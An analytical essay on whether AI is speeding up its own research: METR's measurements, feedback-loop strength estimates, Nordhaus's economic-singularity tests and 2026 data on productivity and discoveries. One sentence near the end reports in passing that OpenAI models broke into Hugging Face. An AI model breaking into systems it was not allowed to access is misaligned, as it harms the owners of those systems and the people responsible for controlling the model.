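Estimates of individual models' time horizons have become very imprecise. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the recent growth rate, that range covers more than a year of progress. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer tell where the model's abilities ended. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

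Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, and not to AI doing research. This suggests a rival explanation for METR's result, which the blogger nostalgebraist sets out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled about a year later. No company has sped up twice, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

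This is the best objection to METR's conclusion. It fits METR's own view that other factors mattered more in late 2025, and METR's evidence that AI has since become the main cause is among the material Anthropic removed. The objection can also be tested, because OpenAI's researchers use coding agents too. If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up a second time, but not if reasoning models were the cause, since OpenAI has already had the gain from those.

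*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the same forum, redraws METR's graph in several ways. The data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier rate. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major cause. The poster guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old pace. A growing feedback loop would produce a pace that rises during the year, but the graph has too few points to support that much detail.

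Industry-wide totals can also mislead. Todd gives the example of revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total revenue growth rises towards tenfold a year, even though neither company is growing faster than before. The frontier of AI capability can appear to accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

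### How much faster does a researcher work?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training, and computing power has not been growing any faster. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for some uncertainty by using a range of two to three times.

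Researchers also need chips for experiments. If chips and labour matter equally, as in the middle case above, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On this estimate, Anthropic's researchers do ten days' work in one. The company's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

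The match is less impressive than it looks, because the squaring depends on a relation between labour and chips that Whitfill and Wu could not establish, and Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. When METR timed software developers in early 2025, tasks took them 19% longer with AI. A year later, METR wrote that AI was probably making developers faster by then, but that its new data were only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

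Other estimates are lower than Cotra's. In a METR survey, technical workers' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR gave reasons why even these figures might be too high. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa accounted for coding being only part of the job and calculated that researchers have become more than twice as productive, if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

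AI is clearly speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to having agents write entire files. The size of the speed-up is less clear, and a twofold speed-up would have very different consequences for the feedback loop of AI improving AI than a tenfold one.

### Naam's case against an explosion

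The technologist Ramez Naam said years ago that AI was producing only better specialized systems. He now accepts that AI is helping to improve itself. In September 2026, five weeks before METR published its assessment, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

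Like Thorstad, Naam argues from diminishing returns. He adds that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that companies have to spend exponentially more to maintain the same pace of progress. Better AI might therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He concedes that he may be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have.

His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all of his co-authors belong. Their model multiplies three quantities:

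loop strength = returns to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better software

Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains itself if their product is more than 1. In the simple model with *r*, doubling the software doubles the research effort, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the loop strength is *r*. In reality, doubling the software less than doubles the research effort, because people and chips still do much of the work.

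Cunningham and colleagues estimated the numbers they thought they could and calculated what the remaining one would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They found that each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts the loop at 60% of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a rough calculation and that the 9% has been rising. In a July 2026 note on the paper, published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

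Naam's figure of five to ten times corresponds to a loop strength of only 0.1 to 0.2. If the whole gap is in how much AI helps researchers, each point on the index would add 1.5% to 3% to their productivity instead of 9%. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, by dprkay's reading of METR's graph. If a point means about the same on both indices, 9% a point compounds to a twelvefold gain in productivity in a year, which happens to match what Anthropic's staff report. At 1.5% to 3% a point, productivity would be 1.5 to 2.4 times as high after a year.

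The disagreement is mainly about data, specifically how much faster researchers work with AI. The 9% figure relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. If they overestimate that help by a factor of two, the figure falls to about 4.5%. If their labour also accounts for only half of the research input, and chips for the rest, it falls to a little over 2%, which is within Naam's range.

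Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration is already out of date. METR has since found some at Anthropic, though the rival explanations make it uncertain whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

Some of the disagreement is about words. METR complains in its note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for research with no humans in it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask instead whether AI could keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Cotra and Naam could both be right, because Cotra's claim that Anthropic has crossed its threshold is about the pace of progress today, while Naam's is about whether the loop could keep going without more people and chips.

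### What a doubling of speed implies

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. If its strength is 0.5, each improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, as in the shrinking series that Good's argument failed to exclude. The series adds up to twice the original improvement. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, progress settles at twice its old pace. For a loop of strength *s* below 1, the settled pace is 1 / (1 − *s*) times the old one.

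The table applies this formula to the estimates above. The loop strengths for METR are calculated from the pace it measured, on the generous assumptions that AI caused all of the increase and that the pace has already settled.

| Estimate | Loop strength | Settled pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.25 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| METR, Anthropic only | 0.5 | 1.9 |
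| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Every value in the table is below 1, so an explosive loop isn't needed to explain what METR measured. But if METR's figure for Anthropic is correct, the loop is probably stronger than Naam thinks, although the sudden arrival of good coding agents could temporarily push progress above its settled pace.

An explosive loop would also pass through a doubling, and it might look the same at that moment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number much like the loop strength, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. Just as a disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person, AI progress amplifies itself when each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. The paper concludes that AI could reach this point before any acceleration is visible, and that progress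 can be rapid without reaching it.

Extrapolating from METR's result is risky because one doubling doesn't show that there will be another. Cotra writes in the subtitle that the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Loop strength can rise as AI takes over more of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. It can also fall as the remaining work runs into shortages of chips, data or good judgment. Still, the doubling makes it harder to argue that AI's help with AI research is negligible.

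### Telling a fading loop from a growing one

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement. Anthropic's models used to take about a year to gain 15 points on the index, and they now take a little over six months. If each further 15-point gain takes less time than the last, the loop is growing. If each takes about six months, progress has settled at a higher pace. If each takes longer than the last, the speed-up was temporary, as it would be if reasoning models had caused it and their benefits were running out.

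Settling the question will take more than one repetition. METR's confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not tell whether a rise from 2 to 2.5 times the old pace was real or noise. Benchmarks also have maximum scores, and progress appears to slow as models approach them, whether or not it has. dprkay suggests that the index may tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

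A second test is whether progress stays fast when the other inputs stop growing. Companies have been hiring and buying chips throughout, and a weak feedback loop can sustain a fast pace only with that help. The cost of AI's own work could also limit the loop. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, spending on AI among the company's heavier users of it doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 per researcher per day. If speeding up research takes ever more computing power, the budget will constrain the loop.

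The best evidence would come from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, then compare what the teams achieve. The researchers admit that this would be expensive, but it would answer the question that Whitfill and Wu could not. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with twice of both. Companies could also publish what share of their technical advances AI produces and how much they spend on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that spending.

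## Evidence from economic output and scientific discovery

Anthropic removed much of the best evidence from METR's assessment, but economic growth figures are public. If technology were about to change human affairs beyond prediction or control, signs might appear in output, pay or the rate of scientific discovery. Whether they would appear early enough to be useful depends on the speed of the change. In Bostrom's illustration, machine intelligence becomes infinite in 18 months, which is only enough time for six quarterly economic reports. If a singularity took decades, the signs would be visible long before it arrived.

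Economic figures also test a different claim from the one METR's measurements test. Ordinary economic growth would count against the broader claim that technology is transforming human affairs, but it would not refute an intelligence explosion, because machines could improve explosively inside data centres while most people's work went on as before.

### Nordhaus's model

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what a slow singularity would look like in economic statistics and set the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used 30% a year for the whole world. Both rates are far outside historical experience. Davidson notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread.

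Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The amount of labour stays fixed, while each unit of information capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If it is below 1, extra computers are of little use without extra people, so the fixed supply of labour limits output and growth fades. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, capital takes over more and more of production, and growth accelerates.

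The acceleration comes from capital's rising share of income. If effective capital (its quantity multiplied by its productivity) grows 15% a year, it adds 5 percentage points to annual output growth when capital earns a third of all income, and 12 points when capital earns 80%. Part of the extra output then pays for more capital, which speeds up growth again. This process doesn't require machines to design better machines. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates here even though the rate of innovation never changes.

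With an elasticity of 1.25, growth in Nordhaus's simulation becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages soar too, because labour receives a small share of an enormous output. But the date depends heavily on the elasticity. Growth in the simulation passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. For that share to rise from a third to 80%, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to increase eightfold, from one half to four. At an elasticity of 1.25, this requires about 33,000 times as much effective capital per worker, which takes 74 years at 15% growth a year. At an elasticity of 2, it requires only 64 times as much, which takes 30 years.

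### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. The results below come from a draft of the article and use US data that mostly end around 2014.

| Test | Why it would signal a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | If not, labour becomes the bottleneck | Ambiguous: the elasticity was close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Output should pull further and further ahead of the inputs | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
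| Is capital's share of income rising? | As machines do more of the work, their owners earn more of the income | Positive, but at 0.47 points a year the share would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Is capital growing faster than output? | Ever better capital should pile up | Negative: capital was falling slowly relative to output |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | The share should approach 100% | Positive, but more than a century from dominance |
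| Is productivity accelerating outside information technology? | If statistics miss improvements in computers, the industries that use them should still benefit | Negative |

So two tests were weakly positive and four were negative or ambiguous. Nordhaus's tentative conclusion was that the singularity was "not near".

Nordhaus's reading of the productivity figures was fair, but projecting a straight line is an odd way to date an acceleration. With an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital growing 15% a year, capital's share rises by only about 0.6 points a year at first, hardly faster than the rise he found in the data. So his third test could not easily distinguish an economy heading for a singularity within a lifetime from one that was not. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that he relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

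### The tests in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, though every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s had faster quarters. Some of the growth came from the AI building boom. Building a data centre counts towards output whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive.

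Output per hour is therefore a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth over the past two years. In February, according to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw productivity taking off. He estimated that it rose 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". If growth stayed at 2.7% a year, output per hour would double in 26 years instead of 50. The later figure of 2.1% is not evidence that growth is still rising.

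It is also unclear whether AI caused the improvement. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes it mainly to companies shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. They consider generative AI's effect on productivity small so far.

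The fall in labour's share of income looks more like Nordhaus's singularity, but it may have other causes. The International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which put 2026 on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. But capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus wrote, long before language models could replace workers. The income that doesn't go to workers also includes money set aside to replace ageing equipment. AI chips become obsolete quickly, so a data-centre boom can lower labour's share without replacing any workers.

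Brynjolfsson's group at Stanford reruns three of Nordhaus's tests every month, along with other indicators, in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The group dropped the test that compares capital with output because AI could raise or lower the ratio. Capital might accumulate before it becomes very useful, then produce more and more per unit. Nordhaus's negative result on that test was therefore never clear evidence against an approaching singularity.

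On 1 July 2026 the group rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. It rated none as contradictory, but saw "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% of the values in a simulation based on its history up to 2019, and as strong if it is higher than 95%. Six indicators were rated mild or strong, more than the two or three expected by chance alone, although several of the indicators overlap.

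The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. They went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business capital, both of which have long been rising. The simulation starts from each trend's 2010 level, so a trend that merely continues at its old pace will eventually count as strong evidence. Output growth and both measures of productivity growth, which would have to rise in a singularity, were rated neutral.

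Another neutral indicator concerns whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves. The Stanford researchers follow a dollar spent on electronics down the supply chain and calculate how much of it pays for capital and how much for labour. If machines made machines without human help, the whole dollar would go to capital. Capital's share has been flat or falling slightly.

Rising interest rates might be an earlier sign, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June and mild in July. Government deficits and borrowing for data centres can also raise rates.

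The growth of AI computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier rate was probably high partly because the starting point was small. Current growth is still very fast, but it is exponential, and a singularity that depended on ever faster growth in hardware would require faster than exponential growth. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to running them. Epoch expects this growth to slow too.

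### Are discoveries coming faster?

An acceleration may appear in discoveries before it appears in economic output, because a discovery can take years to become a product. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush had AI agents collect public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, audited the results as best they could, and checked whether the totals had risen more steeply since January. They counted every discovery, whether or not AI was credited, so that the totals would include discoveries made with unreported AI help.

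The change was sharpest in cybersecurity. The table shows the number of security flaws recorded in cURL (a data transfer tool), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
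| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI is credited with finding most of the additional flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but only about 1% of Microsoft's flaws this year. People may also be finding more flaws because they are spending far more on the search. Many of the new flaws are minor. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. That gap may narrow, since attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public.

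In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) found no increase in the number of results per paper, and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022. Old lists of open problems are a better measure, because nobody can add easy ones afterwards. By August, AI had helped to solve two problems from such lists and half of another. METR called this weak evidence.

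The researchers found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. In a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The contest is especially relevant because an intelligence explosion should make the training time fall faster and faster.

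Cunningham and Rush found the result puzzling, and it is, because AI tends to do best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check all but one of these records by running the program. Companies have little reason to hide improvements to a chess program, though they may be keeping their best training methods secret. Perhaps hardly anyone has spent much money on using AI to improve such programs, or perhaps decades of expert work have left few easy improvements.

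### The proofs of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics became much stronger within weeks of METR's study. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved one by August 2026, and by early September an OpenAI model had solved another, about the equations that describe fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams thinks the proof might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

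Solutions have accelerated, from one in 26 years to two in about three months. Both problems are also on a list of eighteen that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998. AI had already helped to settle a third problem on that list, the Jacobian conjecture, earlier in the year, bringing the total for 2026 to three, compared with four in the previous 27 years.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson's conclusion that the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson no longer expects that anyone will ever need him to prove a theorem, but he still unloads the dishwasher. He says that twenty years ago he would have agreed that the news of September 2026 looked like the beginning of a singularity. This test is a good guard against changing the criteria afterwards, but it can't show what will follow the beginning. A change confined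 to mathematics would not be a singularity by von Neumann's or Vinge's definition.

Mathematics is unusually easy for AI to speed up because a computer can check a proof, and nobody has to grow cells, build a factory or persuade a customer. Patel, quoted at length in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), argues that AI research is similar enough for AI to speed it up soon too. METR's flat series for algorithms are some evidence against his view, but the record in mathematics looked just as flat in early 2025.

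The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

This is striking progress on work that people pay for, but it doesn't show that progress is accelerating. Any score capped at 100% will eventually trace an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle, regardless of how the machines' abilities are changing. Two other leading models scored only about 21%. Clients also have to spend time finding out which results are among the good 41%, so they save less than the score suggests.

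### Bottlenecks or a delay?

The Australian economist John Quiggin expects the effects to stay narrow. In October 2026 he reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the title *The Singularity has been postponed*. He argued that computing had advanced rapidly while transport and much else had barely changed. The book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, although he could download many other books in minutes.

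Quiggin's economic argument, restated in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), is about demand. Suppose the price of computation halves. If people then buy twice as much, they spend the same as before, and computing's share of the economy does not change. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more, and if they buy only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less. Quiggin says the result has been close to the first case for decades. For computing to take over the economy, people would have to keep spending more on it as its price fell.

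Nordhaus had similarly found that the industries with the fastest-falling prices were losing a little of their share of spending, which reduced overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Quiggin now thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform coding and mathematics while leaving many other fields largely unaffected than to take over the economy, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

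The history of computing is good evidence about machines that people use, but weaker evidence about machines that replace their users. In Nordhaus's example of an aircraft, going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on it. So Quiggin's argument is strong as long as people remain necessary for most work, but whether they will is disputed.

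Other economists accept much more of what technologists say about AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, with effects arriving after "long and variable lags". People in the industry have forecast growth of 10–15%, 30% and even 100%. At 4.5% a year, the economy would double in about 16 years. That growth rate would be extraordinary for a rich country but still far below Nordhaus's threshold.

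Brynjolfsson attributes the delay to the investment phase, when a company has to pay to retrain its staff and redesign its work before it benefits from a new technology. Electricity is the usual example. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories surged only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

The Nobel laureate Michael Spence goes further in Khanna's *Now you see it, now you don't* (2026), saying that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. That could be true of free services and better products, which GDP measures badly. But anyone who relies on this argument can't use GDP as evidence for or against a singularity. Nordhaus's sixth test also limits how much the statistics could miss, since unmeasured improvements in computers should still raise measured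 output in the industries that use them.

Smith, an economist who writes a popular blog, increasingly doubts that an explosion driven by recursive self-improvement is the right subject for debate, though almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about it. There is a good case for his view. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so without any explosion, and AI could put millions of people out of work at growth rates economists would call normal. But whether an explosion happens still affects how much time people have to respond. A government can amend its labour laws several times while the economy doubles over 16 years, but probably not in the few months machine intelligence would take to double in an explosion.

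### How long can the delay last?

The delay with electricity lasted about forty years. Believers in a singularity can't appeal to a delay that long, because a change that gives people forty years to adapt is not beyond prediction or control. Many believers also expect superintelligent machines to do the reorganizing, which should shorten the delay.

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a singularity is under way. If it is, they put the chance of a clear break in productivity growth, say three years in a row above 5%, at 50% within five years, 80% within ten and 95% within twenty. If it isn't, they put the chance at 5% over the whole twenty years. If five years pass without such a break, their 20% estimate should fall to about 12%. It should be 5% after ten years and about 1% after twenty. Someone who expects longer delays will lower their estimate more slowly, but should say in advance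 by how much.

When economic data can test a singularity forecast depends on whose forecast it is. Altman and Musk say that the singularity has already begun, so ordinary productivity growth in 2031 would count against them, and in 2036 it would count heavily. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, so his forecast could reasonably be given a few more years. Kurzweil's claims are harder to check because, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes, he avoided turning his ideas into forecasts of GDP growth in *The Singularity Is Near*. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that could be used as a test. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the US economy grows 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Growth of 3% in 2030 would show that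 the extreme scenario had not happened by its stated date, but not that AI had stopped improving.

It is much harder to blame a delay if AI fails to speed up progress on the algorithms in METR's study. A better chess program needs no factory, retrained staff or willing customers, and results from the contest to train a small language model are available almost at once. If people spend heavily on AI for these problems and progress is no faster by the end of 2028, slow-moving companies will not be the reason.
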